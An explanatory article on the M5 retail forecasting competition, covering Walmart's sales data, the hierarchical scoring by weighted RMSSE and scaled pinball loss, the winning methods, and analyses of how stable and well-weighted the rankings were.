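# Statistical and Deep Learning Methods for Time-Series Forecasting: Evidence from the M5 Competition

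## The M5 competition: data, task and scoring

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the number of cartons of one brand of milk a shop sells each day. Time-series forecasting means estimating the values that come next. Retailers need these estimates for every product in every shop to decide what to order and how much to keep in stock.

Researchers compare forecasting methods by testing them on data that the forecasters have not seen, because mathematics alone cannot settle which method works best on real sales. The best-known trials are the M competitions, named for the initial of their founder, Spyros Makridakis. The organisers publish the history of many series, hold back the most recent data and score every entry against it. In the first three competitions, published in 1982, 1993 and 2000, fairly simple methods and combinations of forecasts did about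 as well as elaborate ones. M4, in 2018, again showed the value of combining forecasts, but the more complex machine-learning methods were significantly more accurate than the simple ones.

M5 followed in 2020 with data from Walmart, the world's largest retailer. It ran from 2 March to 30 June, according to the organisers' web page (University of Nicosia, *M5 competition*). *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports 7,092 participants in 5,507 teams from 101 countries. *The M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022), a later overview, lists what was new: many more machine-learning entries, a full test of how well teams could estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts, inputs other than past sales, series that move together, and series with long runs of zeros.

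### Families of method, and local against global models

Statistical methods have a fixed, simple structure. Exponential smoothing, the one that matters most in M5, keeps a running estimate of the current level of sales and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is sales on day $t$ and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The forecast for tomorrow is $\ell_t$. Richer versions add a trend and a weekly pattern. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), the other classic method, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors.

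Gradient boosting is a machine learning method that combines decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions (is it a Saturday? did the product sell more than four units last week?) and predicts one number for each resulting group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. Most M5 teams used LightGBM, a free implementation.

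Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on past data. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. An ensemble, or combination, averages the forecasts of several models, which can come from any of these families.

Much of the argument about M5 depends on the distinction between local and global methods, which is separate from the division into families. *ModelRadar* (2025) defines local methods as those that build a separate model for each series, and global methods as those that train one model on all the series in the collection. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) draws the same distinction, based on whether a model learns its parameters from an individual series or from a large set of them. The M5 organisers call global training "cross-learning".

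In practice the two distinctions overlap heavily. ARIMA and exponential smoothing are purely local in their common forms, so *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), which compares global models, includes neither. Trees and neural networks are nearly always global in retail work. But a global model can also be simple, and the same comparison includes a single linear regression fitted to all the series together.

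Much of the appeal of global models comes from the amount of data they can use. The average M5 series for one product in one store is about 1,500 days long, and a local model has only that series to learn from. A global model trained on the whole collection has some 46 million daily values, so it can support far more parameters. The drawback is computing time, because local models can run in parallel on as many processors as a company owns, while global models are harder to split up. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2023) describes this difficulty at an Indonesian online retailer that sells more than half a million different products a day.

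### The Walmart data

The data are daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores: four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. They cover the 1,969 days from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. The products are 1,437 foods, 1,047 household goods and 565 hobby items, and these three categories divide into seven departments.

Besides the sales data, the organisers supplied explanatory variables, which are other inputs that might help predict future sales. A calendar lists special events, such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, and classes each as sporting, cultural, national or religious. Prices are weekly averages for each product in each store, and a missing price means the store did not sell the product that week.

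The remaining variable concerns the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which gives poorer households money for food on a debit card. Each state pays it out on set days of the month. For each state and day, the variable is 1 if stores there accept SNAP purchases and 0 if not. The organisers class SNAP days as promotions, and they do affect food sales. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) lists ten such days a month in every state. These are the first ten days in California, and ten days scattered over the first fifteen in Texas and Wisconsin. A model given only the day of the week would miss this pattern.

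The M5 data lack some useful information. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, mention weather, product reviews and fuel prices as information that other retail data sets may include. The M5 data also have no record of what was on the shelf. Ziel (2021) points out in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that a zero can mean that nobody wanted the product, or that it was out of stock or in the wrong place. M5 teams were therefore forecasting sales, which are close to demand but not the same.

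Many days in the product-store series have zero sales. Forecasters classify such series by their average demand interval and the squared coefficient of variation of the amounts sold. The average demand interval is the number of days since the first sale divided by the number of days with a sale. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and its square measures how much the size of a sale varies. The usual cut-offs are 1.32 for the interval, or a sale on about three days in four, and 0.49 for the squared coefficient. Series with more frequent sales are called smooth if the amounts are steady and erratic if they vary widely. Series with less frequent sales are called intermittent if the amounts are steady and lumpy if they vary widely.

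Theodorou and colleagues found that 73.35% of the 30,490 product-store series are intermittent, 17.01% lumpy, 6.76% smooth and 2.88% erratic, so about nine in ten have frequent zeros. Long and colleagues, using the same cut-offs, get shares within about one and a half percentage points of these. They also found that zeros make up 74.5% of entries in the intermittent series and 61% in the lumpy ones. Their figures imply that roughly two-thirds of all entries are zero. These proportions rule out some common accuracy measures.

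### Twelve levels and coherent forecasts

Retailers need to forecast sales of each product in each store, but they also need forecasts to plan staffing for a store, purchasing for a department and cash for the company. M5 therefore scored forecasts at twelve levels of aggregation, each a different way of adding up the same sales.

| Level | Unit sales for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole company sample | 1 |
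| 2 | state | 3 |
| 3 | store | 10 |
| 4 | category | 3 |
| 5 | department | 7 |
| 6 | state and category | 9 |
| 7 | state and department | 21 |
| 8 | store and category | 30 |
| 9 | store and department | 70 |
| 10 | product, all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | product and store | 30,490 |
| | Total | 42,840 |

The levels are numbered roughly from coarse to fine, but they do not form a single tree. One product's sales in a Dallas store would count towards the store and state totals and also towards the department and category totals, and neither of these hierarchies is nested in the other.

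In the accuracy track, where teams gave a single number for each series and day, the organisers accepted forecasts for level 12 only. Each entry covered 30,490 series over 28 days, about 854,000 numbers, which the scoring program added up to get forecasts for the other eleven levels. Every entry was therefore coherent, meaning that the forecasts for the parts added up exactly to the forecast for the whole. Without this rule, a team could have forecast 1,000 units for a department while the forecasts for that department's products summed to 900, and a purchasing manager and a store manager using the same entry would have made conflicting plans.

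Teams could use any method and forecast at any level, as long as they converted the results into level-12 forecasts. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of a widely used forecasting textbook, describes the main standard ways to do this.

Bottom-up forecasting predicts each of the $m$ lowest series and adds:

$$\tilde{y}_h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat{y}_{j,h}$$

The hat marks an original forecast for $h$ days ahead, and the tilde marks a coherent one. Summing the bottom-level forecasts loses no information, but the bottom-level series are noisy and hard to model. Summing is also the simplest method in M5, since the scoring program did the addition.

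Top-down forecasting predicts the total and splits it by past shares:

$$\tilde{y}_{j,h} = p_j\,\hat{y}_h, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sum_t y_{j,t}}{\sum_t y_t}$$

Top-down forecasting predicts total sales and divides them among products according to their past shares. If a product in one store has made up 0.05% of all past unit sales and the forecast for the total is 40,000, that product's forecast is 20. This requires only one model, and the total is a smooth series with a clear weekly pattern. But every product's forecast then rises and falls with the total, regardless of the product's own seasonality or price, and the shares become outdated as tastes change. Top-down forecasts at the lower levels are also biased even when the forecast of the total is unbiased.

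Middle-out forecasting starts at an intermediate level. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) forecast the 70 store-department series of level 9. They summed these forecasts to get levels 1 to 8, and split them down to level 12 using each product's share of its department's sales over the previous four weeks. Their paper also covers reconciliation, in which a forecaster predicts all 42,840 series separately and then adjusts them with a linear transformation so that they add up across levels.

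The organisers ran 24 benchmark methods. The strongest, ES_bu, is a local, bottom-up statistical method that automatically selects the best exponential smoothing model for each product-store series and adds up the forecasts, without using prices or events. Two cruder benchmarks set a minimum standard. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same day a week earlier.

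### Two tracks and two phases

M5 consisted of two contests on the same data, each with $50,000 in prizes. The accuracy track took point forecasts, one number per series per day, meant as an estimate of average sales. The uncertainty track took nine quantile forecasts per series per day. A quantile forecast is a value that sales should stay below with a stated probability, so if the 0.975 quantile for a product is 8, the forecaster expects sales above 8 on one day in forty. One of the nine was the median. The other eight formed pairs marking the ends of central ranges that should contain actual sales 50% of the time (the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995).

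Participants in both tracks had to forecast the next 28 days, a span the organisers chose to match the decisions that companies base on such forecasts. The organisers picked the final stretch of dates at random from about six years of Walmart data, but required that more than five years of history come before it and that some special events fall near the end.

Kaggle, an online platform where data scientists compete on prediction problems, hosted the contest in two phases.

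- In the validation phase, from the start of March to 31 May, teams had the sales for days 1 to 1,913 and forecast days 1,914 to 1,941 (25 April to 22 May 2016). They could submit up to five entries a day. Kaggle scored each one at once against the hidden sales and posted the score on a live ranking, the public leaderboard. Passover, Orthodox Easter, Cinco de Mayo and Mother's Day fell in this stretch.
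- In the test phase, from 1 to 30 June, teams received the real sales for those 28 days and forecast days 1,942 to 1,969 (23 May to 19 June 2016). This time there was no feedback at all. Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA basketball finals fell in the period.

Only the test phase counted for the prizes. Each team had to commit to one set of forecasts, and if it chose none, Kaggle took the set with the best validation score. As in real forecasting, teams could not see the sales they were predicting. But because they had five scored attempts a day during validation, they could keep adjusting a model to fit those 28 days without improving its forecasts for the next 28. The organisers advised teams to use the leaderboard to check a method, not to tune it.

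Of the 5,507 teams in M5, 2,939 submitted only during the validation phase, 1,434 submitted in both phases, and 1,134 joined in the test phase. More than half the teams therefore never revised their forecasts after the last four weeks of history were released, which matters when interpreting the percentage of teams that a benchmark beat. The organisers also know little about what most teams did, because privacy rules kept them from seeing the details. The exceptions were the winners, who had to hand over code and documentation to collect a prize, and a few teams that volunteered the information. Conclusions about which family of methods did well in M5 therefore describe the top-ranked teams.

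### Scoring point forecasts

The accuracy track needed a score that works for a single slow-selling toy and for the sales of the whole company. Raw errors will not do, since an error of 50 units is trivial for a state and absurd for the toy. Percentage errors will not do either, because they divide by actual sales, and actual sales are so often zero. The organisers settled on the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, which divides a method's error by the error of a naive forecast on the same series:

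$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{B}}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\left(\hat{y}_{n+k}-y_{n+k}\right)^2, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\left(y_{s+1}-y_s\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of days of history, $h$ is the 28 days to forecast, $y_t$ is actual sales and $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast. The numerator, $A$, is the mean squared error over the forecast period. The denominator, $B$, is the mean squared error over the history from always predicting that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. It excludes days before the product's first sale, because many products came on the market after January 2011. Lower scores are better.

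Suppose a product sold 2, 0, 3, 0 and 2 units on five successive days. The day-to-day changes are −2, +3, −3 and +2, and the mean of their squares is (4 + 9 + 9 + 4)/4 = 6.5. If the forecast for the next two days is 1 and 1, and actual sales are 0 and 2, both errors have size 1. The mean squared error is therefore 1, and the RMSSE is $\sqrt{1/6.5}$, or about 0.39.

A score below 1 does not necessarily mean that a method beat the naive forecast, because the numerator measures errors up to 28 days ahead, while the denominator measures the naive forecast's errors one day ahead on past data. The denominator adjusts for the size and volatility of the series. The fair comparison is with the naive forecast's score over the same 28 days, which the organisers calculated as one of their benchmarks.

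M5 squares the errors because absolute errors can favor a forecast of zero for products that sell nothing on most days. For example, a product that sells nothing on three days out of four and 4 units on the fourth averages 1 a day. A forecast of 0 every day has absolute errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a mean of 1, while a forecast of 1 every day has errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.5. Absolute error therefore favors the forecast of 0, under which the shop would never restock the product. Squared error favors the forecast of 1, which has a mean of 12/4 = 3, compared with 16/4 = 4 for the forecast of 0. Absolute errors, which M4 used, are simpler and less sensitive to a single unusual day.

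The forecast $f$ that minimises the expected squared error $E[(Y-f)^2]$ is the mean. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $-2E[Y-f]=0$, so $f=E[Y]$. The forecast that minimises the expected absolute error is the median, which is zero for any product that sells on fewer than half its days. Makridakis and colleagues wanted forecasts of average sales, so they used squared errors.

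The structure of M5 provides a further reason, though the organisers do not emphasise it. The average sales of a department equal the sum of the average sales of its products, so good level-12 forecasts of the mean add up to good forecasts at every level above. Medians do not add up this way, and the sum of 30,490 medians, most of them zero, falls far below Walmart's actual sales.

### From one series to one number

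The overall score is a weighted sum of the RMSSE values of all 42,840 series, the weighted RMSSE or WRMSSE:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \cdot \text{RMSSE}_i$$

The organisers weighted each series in proportion to its dollar sales (units times price) over the last 28 days of the training data, so a product that sold nothing in that period has no weight. M4 weighted all series equally.

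Every level gets the same total weight, and the reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Write $d_i$ for the dollar sales of series $i$ over those 28 days and $D$ for the dollar sales of the whole sample. Each level divides up the same sales, only into different piles, so the $d_i$ within any one level always sum to $D$. The twelve levels together sum to $12D$, and the weights have to sum to 1, which gives

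$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{12D}, \qquad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{one level}} w_i = \frac{D}{12D} = \frac{1}{12}$$

Each level counts for one twelfth, or 8.33%, of the score. The organisers saw no obvious reason to prefer one level to another, since M5 did not concern any particular business decision.

Because the score weights all levels equally, it weights individual series very unequally. The single series at level 1 counts for as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. A store with a tenth of the sales has a weight of 0.83%, and an average product-store series has a weight of about one in 366,000. Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 series, less than 0.4% of the total, but make up three quarters of the score. Ma and Fildes conclude that a method can be the best at the bottom level and still be outperformed at the levels above.

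Suppose 10,000 products each sell 1 unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1, independently of one another. A forecaster who predicts 0.95 for every product raises the root mean squared error for each one only from 1 to about 1.001. In the total, the random variations mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 100 around a mean of 10,000, but the shortfalls of 0.05 do not cancel and add up to 500. The root mean squared error of the total is then about 510, about five times that of an unbiased forecaster. Getting the overall level of sales right therefore matters a great deal under WRMSSE, and a team can do so only through the sum of its 30,490 separate forecasts.

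### Scoring quantile forecasts

In the uncertainty track, teams could not forecast only the level-12 series and sum the results, because the quantiles of individual series do not generally add up to the quantile of their total. For example, if the 0.975 quantile of daily sales is 8 for each of a hundred products, the 0.975 quantile of their total is well below 800 unless all the products sell unusually well on the same days. Teams therefore submitted nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 series, almost 10.8 million numbers for the 28 days.

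The score rests on the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. For a probability $u$, a forecast $q$ and actual sales $y$, it is

$$L_u(y,q) = \begin{cases} u\,(y-q) & \text{if } q \le y \\ (1-u)\,(q-y) & \text{if } q > y \end{cases}$$

With $u = 0.975$ and a forecast of 5, the loss is 0.025 × 2 = 0.05 if actual sales are 3 and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 if they are 7, which is 39 times as much for a miss of the same size. This asymmetry makes the true $u$-quantile the forecast with the lowest expected loss. Raising the forecast $q$ slightly increases the loss at rate $1-u$ when sales are below $q$ and reduces it at rate $u$ when they are above it. If $F$ is the probability that sales fall below $q$, the two effects balance when $(1-u)F = u(1-F)$, which simplifies to $F = u$.

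As with RMSSE, the organisers scaled the loss by the naive forecast's past error on the same series, except that here they took the mean absolute error:

$$\text{SPL}_i(u) = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} L_u(y_t,q_t)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\left|y_t-y_{t-1}\right|}, \qquad \text{WSPL} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{1}{9}\sum_{u}\text{SPL}_i(u)$$

SPL is the scaled pinball loss, and WSPL is its weighted version. The product that sold 2, 0, 3, 0 and 2 has a naive mean absolute error of 10/4 = 2.5, and dividing the two losses above by 2.5 gives 0.02 and 0.78. Again, the weights are shares of dollar sales over the last 28 days of training data, and each level counts for one twelfth.

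At $u = 0.5$ the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so the best forecast is the median. For the product that sells on one day in four, 0 is therefore the right forecast for the middle quantile of the uncertainty track, even though it is wrong in the accuracy track. This meant teams could not just reuse their point forecasts. Ziel describes two alternatives, which are to predict each of the nine quantiles directly or to predict a whole probability distribution and read the quantiles off it. Direct prediction targets exactly what is scored, but each quantile adds computation, and the results can be impossible, such as a 0.75 quantile below the median. Quantiles read off a distribution are always in the right order, but the distribution needs the right shape, which is hard to find for sales that are mostly zeros with an occasional burst.

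## The final scores and how far they depend on the scoring rule

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university who entered as YJ_STU, won the accuracy track with a WRMSSE of 0.520. The next four teams scored between 0.528 and 0.536. ES_bu, the strongest benchmark, scored 0.671, the seasonal naive forecast 0.847 and the naive forecast 1.752. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues put the winning improvements in M3 and M4 at less than 10%.

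| Place | Team | Level 1 (company) | Level 6 (state and category) | Level 9 (store and department) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YJ_STU | 0.199 | 0.390 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| 2 | Matthias | 0.186 | 0.381 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| 3 | mf | 0.236 | 0.405 | 0.600 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| 4 | monsaraida | 0.254 | 0.411 | 0.579 | 0.886 | 0.536 |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 0.213 | 0.416 | 0.595 | 0.897 | 0.536 |
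| – | ES_bu | 0.426 | 0.577 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |

Four of these teams built their forecasts on gradient boosted trees, and mf used only neural networks. The team in 50th place scored 0.576, still 14.2% better than ES_bu.

Most teams did much worse. Of the 5,507 teams, 2,666 beat the naive forecast, 1,972 beat the seasonal naive forecast and 415 beat ES_bu. The margin over ES_bu was more than 5% for 249 teams, more than 10% for 106, more than 15% for 42 and more than 20% for only the top five.

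From the 415 teams that beat bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu), Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, derives the deliberately provocative rule of thumb that anyone who sets out to beat it has a 7.5% chance of success. He grants that many teams may have lost interest, and 2,939 teams did submit nothing during the test phase. But dropouts explain only part of the low success rate, because even if all 415 came from the 2,568 teams that submitted in the test phase, only 16% of those teams beat ES_bu. A retailer should not expect a machine-learning model to beat exponential smoothing without a good deal of work.

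### Where the winning margin came from

An entry's overall score is the plain average of its scores at the twelve levels, so the gap between two entries can be split by level. The table below shows ES_bu's score minus the winner's at each level, and each difference as a share of the total.

| Level | ES_bu | Winner | Gap | Share of total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 company | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.227 | 12.6% |
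| 2 state | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.204 | 11.3% |
| 3 store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 10.0% |
| 4 category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.201 | 11.1% |
| 5 department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.192 | 10.6% |
| 6 state and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.187 | 10.4% |
| 7 state and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.180 | 10.0% |
| 8 store and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.163 | 9.0% |
| 9 store and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.155 | 8.6% |
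| 10 product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.046 | 2.5% |
| 11 product and state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.040 | 2.2% |
| 12 product and store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.031 | 1.7% |

The gaps at levels 1 to 9 sum to 1.689 and those at levels 10 to 12 to 0.117. Dividing by twelve gives

$$\frac{1.689}{12}+\frac{0.117}{12} \approx 0.141+0.010 = 0.151$$

Levels 1 to 9, which contain 154 series, account for about 93% of the winning margin, and the 30,490 product-store series for less than 2%.

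The rest of the top 50 show the same pattern, beating ES_bu on average by 40% at level 1, about 23% at levels 5 to 7 and 3% at levels 10 to 12. All of them beat it at levels 1 to 9, but some did worse than it at one or more of levels 10 to 12. The runner-up, for example, had an error of 1.023 at level 10, against 1.012 for ES_bu.

Noise explains much of the difference. At the upper levels, where chance variations largely cancel, a good model can learn the trend and the weekly pattern. Sales of one product in one store vary mostly by chance, so any sensible estimate of the average does nearly as well as any other. Level-12 scores in the top 50 range from 0.875 to 0.912, while level-1 scores range from 0.162 to 0.359. Errors at levels 10 to 12 also grew over the 28-day forecast period, unlike at most higher levels. At many levels, errors were larger at weekends, so even the leading teams had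 missed part of the weekly pattern.

Among the top 50 teams, different teams led at different levels. Im had the best score at levels 3, 7, 8 and 9. Matthias Anderer, the runner-up, led at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and mf led at levels 10 and 11. Daniela A, who finished 28th, had the best forecast of the company total, and wyzJack_STU, who finished sixth, had the best product-store forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues calculated that using the best team at every level would have scored 0.508, 2.3% better than the winner. Nobody could have picked those teams in advance, and their forecasts would not have added up across levels.

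Im's lead over Anderer came from the bottom levels of the hierarchy, unlike his lead over ES_bu, which came from the top levels. Averaged over levels 1 to 9, Anderer was slightly ahead, at 0.383 against Im's 0.385. Im won because Anderer did badly at levels 10 to 12, where he ranked 48th, 49th and 48th of the top 50.

Based on the scores by level, Im would keep first place under a wide range of level weights. Levels 10 to 12 carry 25% of the WRMSSE. If that share changed, with equal weights kept within levels 1 to 9 and within levels 10 to 12, Im would stay ahead of the rest of the top 50 as long as the share was between about 7% and about two thirds. Anderer would overtake him below that range, and mf would overtake him above it. Im's margin over ES_bu shrinks steadily as levels 10 to 12 gain weight, and it is 3.4% at level 12 alone.

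### Counting every series equally

The organisers also ran a rank test called multiple comparisons with the best. It ranks the methods by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series, averages each method's ranks, and puts an interval around each average. Two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap. Every series has equal weight, whether it is a slow-selling toy in one store or the sales of the whole company.

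On this test the winner came 13th among the top 50 and the runner-up 47th. The third, fourth and fifth teams came 6th, 17th and 29th. SHJ, DenisKokosinskiy_STU and XueWang, who had finished 8th, 10th and 11th in the contest, led the ranking. ES_bu, included for comparison, had a better average rank than nine of the top 50 teams, including the runner-up. In M4, by contrast, the five most accurate methods were also the top five by average rank.

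Makridakis and colleagues conclude that the winning teams concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products, which carried most of the weight, and did less well on the rest. The scores by level suggest that aggregation was the larger cause. Even with each product weighted by its dollar sales, the winner ranked only 13th, 12th and 11th at levels 10, 11 and 12, close to his position in the rank test. Those three levels contain nearly all the series, so an unweighted test in practice measures accuracy at those levels.

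The rank test is therefore a second check on the results, with strong biases of its own. It leaves out 75% of what the WRMSSE covers, and it ignores how much better one forecast is than another. A forecaster who is slightly better on thousands of products that sell once a fortnight can rank above one who is far better on the products that bring in the most revenue.

Kolassa compared the five winning teams with ES_bu series by series. The winner had a lower mean squared error than ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, while ES_bu beat all five teams on 19.3%. The runner-up beat ES_bu on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to the runner-up's file containing only whole numbers. Rounding makes forecasts for slow sellers less accurate because it turns a small average into a forecast of zero, which raises the mean squared error.

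The 6.7% seems at odds with the runner-up's level-12 score, which was slightly better than that of ES_bu (0.907 against 0.915). Both can be true if his forecasts did well on the few products that sell in large numbers, where rounding hardly matters, and slightly worse on almost all the others. His average rank in the rank test was only a little below that of ES_bu, which suggests a closer contest than the 6.7% does.

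### One month of sales

All these results come from a single 28-day period. Ma and Fildes tested how much that matters by rerunning the winner's published code on the last five 28-day blocks of the data, ending with the official test window. For comparison, they also ran their middle-out LightGBM model and a set of simple regressions, one for each product in each store.

| Window (2016) | Winner's models, all levels | Winner's models, level 1 | Winner's models, level 12 | Middle-out model, all levels | Separate regressions, all levels |
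|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 February | 0.617 | 0.455 | 0.823 | 0.534 | 0.852 |
| 29 February to 27 March | 0.632 | 0.470 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| 28 March to 24 April | 0.518 | 0.232 | 0.856 | 0.509 | 0.592 |
| 25 April to 22 May (validation) | 0.634 | 0.540 | 0.825 | 0.576 | 0.661 |
| 23 May to 19 June (test) | 0.518 | 0.201 | 0.866 | 0.567 | 0.669 |

The rerun came within 0.002 of the official score on the test window. In three of the other four windows, the same models scored between 0.617 and 0.634, about a fifth worse. Nearly all the variation came from the upper levels. The level-12 score stayed between 0.823 and 0.866 and was worst in the test window, where Im won the prize. The middle-out model beat Im's models in four of the five windows, once by only 0.001, but lost in the test window. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery".

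In the fourth-place team's own tests, its method scored 0.630, 0.656, 0.509 and 0.613 in the four earlier windows. It then scored 0.535 in the test window, and the team was surprised to finish so high.

The winner's models beat the separate regressions in all five windows, but the margin ranged from 4% to 28%. Ma and Fildes did not rerun ES_bu, so the 22.4% margin over it was measured in only one month.

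Their explanation for the unsteady upper levels lies in how errors add up. Write $e_i$ for the error on product-store series $i$ on a given day. The variance of the error on the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(e_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

Training on product-store series is designed to reduce only the first sum. The second grows when the model is wrong about many products in the same direction on the same day, as might happen during extreme weather. If 10,000 series have independent errors, each with variance 1, the error on the total has a standard deviation of 100. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.001, the almost 100 million terms of the second sum add about 100,000 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to about 332. The individual series have the same scores in both cases. Ma and Fildes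 found that the average correlation between errors rose and fell from window to window, along with the scores at the upper levels.

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, measured the same weakness across the leading entries. They split the 30,490 product-store series at random into two halves of 15,245, ranked the top teams by WRMSSE on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 76 splits, the correlation averaged 0.29 for the top five teams and 0.56 for the top 50. When they used the plain average of RMSSE over all 42,840 series instead, the averages were 1.00 and 0.99.

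The rankings were even less stable over time. The top 50 teams' ranks on the first 14 days of the test window had a correlation of −0.14 with their ranks on the last 14, so doing well in one fortnight did not predict doing well in the next. The correlation was 0.74 at level 12 alone and 0.24 at level 1. The second fortnight is also further from the last known sales, which could lower the correlation, but that was equally true at level 12.

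This instability arises partly because the top five teams' scores lie within 0.016 of one another, so small changes in the data will reorder them. The low correlations are a good reason to ignore the difference between first place and fifth, but they give little reason to doubt the gap between the leading teams and ES_bu, which is almost ten times as wide. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly distrust fine distinctions in the M5 ranking but expect broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, to hold.

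### Picking the wrong entry

Chance also affected which forecasts the teams chose. Only 415 teams beat ES_bu with the set they chose, but 672 had submitted at least one set that would have beaten it. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led the other 257 to choose a worse set.

Experiments by Ma and Fildes show how this could happen. They trained two LightGBM models on all the product-store series, with inputs taken from the winning solution. The recursive model used each day's forecast as an input for the next day, while the direct model predicted every day from information already known at the start. In the validation window the recursive model scored 0.477 and the direct one 0.652. In the test window the recursive model scored 0.660 and the direct one 0.510, which was better than the winner's score. A team choosing between them on the public leaderboard alone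 would have entered the recursive model and finished just ahead of ES_bu. Kaggle would also have selected the recursive model by default.

Some of the 257 cases don't need that explanation. The 5,507 teams made 88,136 submissions, about 16 each. The best of 16 attempts, picked in hindsight, will often look better than anything a careful team could have chosen beforehand, so the 672 overstates how many teams really had a better method than ES_bu.

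Prizes also increase the role of luck. Kolassa, who credits the point to Ma and Fildes, notes that a team gains little from finishing 20th instead of 50th and a lot from reaching the top ten. This favours risky forecasts that are usually poor and occasionally excellent over steady ones, and among thousands of entries some risky forecasts will do well. Im partly guarded against this by checking his models on the last four 28-day windows before the test and considering how much their errors varied as well as their average. Kolassa adds that overfitting to the leaderboard alone cannot explain why gradient boosting does well in contest after contest.

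### Whose decisions the weights serve

The organisers defend the dollar weights by arguing that a retailer loses more from a bad forecast of an expensive, popular product than from one of a product that hardly sells. They argue for weighting all levels equally because a useful method has to work at every level, and because M5 was not meant to support a single decision that would make one level more important.

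The argument for dollar weights within a level is hard to fault. The argument for weighting the levels equally is weaker, because having no reason to prefer one level is a poor reason to give the single company total as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series combined. The stability results also count against equal weighting. Hewamalage and colleagues combined only levels 1 and 12 into a score and varied the weight on level 1. With a weight of about 0.05, the ranking of the top 50 teams was almost as stable as with level 12 alone, and the company total still had about 1,500 times the weight of an average product-store series. Larger weights made the ranking less stable.

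Kolassa's objection is that stores reorder stock product by product, so level 12 matters most for that job. The machine-learning teams also made their smallest gains at that level. The best entry at level 12 improved on ES_bu by 4.4%, the overall winner by 3.4% and the runner-up by 0.9%.

Even that improvement may not change what a store orders. Suppose a store has run out of a product that sells 3 units a week and can order it only in packs of 8. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but both lead the store to order one pack. Kolassa looked at 929 products of a European retailer and found that it could order only 168 of them (18%) in single units. The most common pack held 12 units, and some held 100. Makridakis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small gains in accuracy brought large savings in stock, but Kolassa points out that one covers the monthly sales of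 a whole pharmaceutical company, another covers aircraft spare parts, and the third uses cost assumptions that are unrealistic for retail.

His argument is a reason to value the gains at level 12 less, but not a reason to value the gains at more aggregated levels more. A 30% more accurate forecast of department sales might save a lot in staffing or purchasing, or very little, and M5 collected no evidence on this.

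### More windows and a price on errors

The first remedy is to test over more than one period. Ma and Fildes recommend that future contests use several successive test windows, so that a method has to do well repeatedly. According to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), entrants in the next contest, M6, forecast financial assets at twelve points over almost a year, whereas M1, M3, M4 and M5 each used a single test window. Hewamalage and colleagues also suggest averaging over a longer period, but say someone should first check whether this makes the ranking more stable.

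It is too late to test all the M5 entries on new windows. The submitted forecasts cover only the contest's windows, so testing on others would require rerunning the methods, and the organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50. Ma and Fildes could rerun the winner because the rules required prize-winners to hand over their code.

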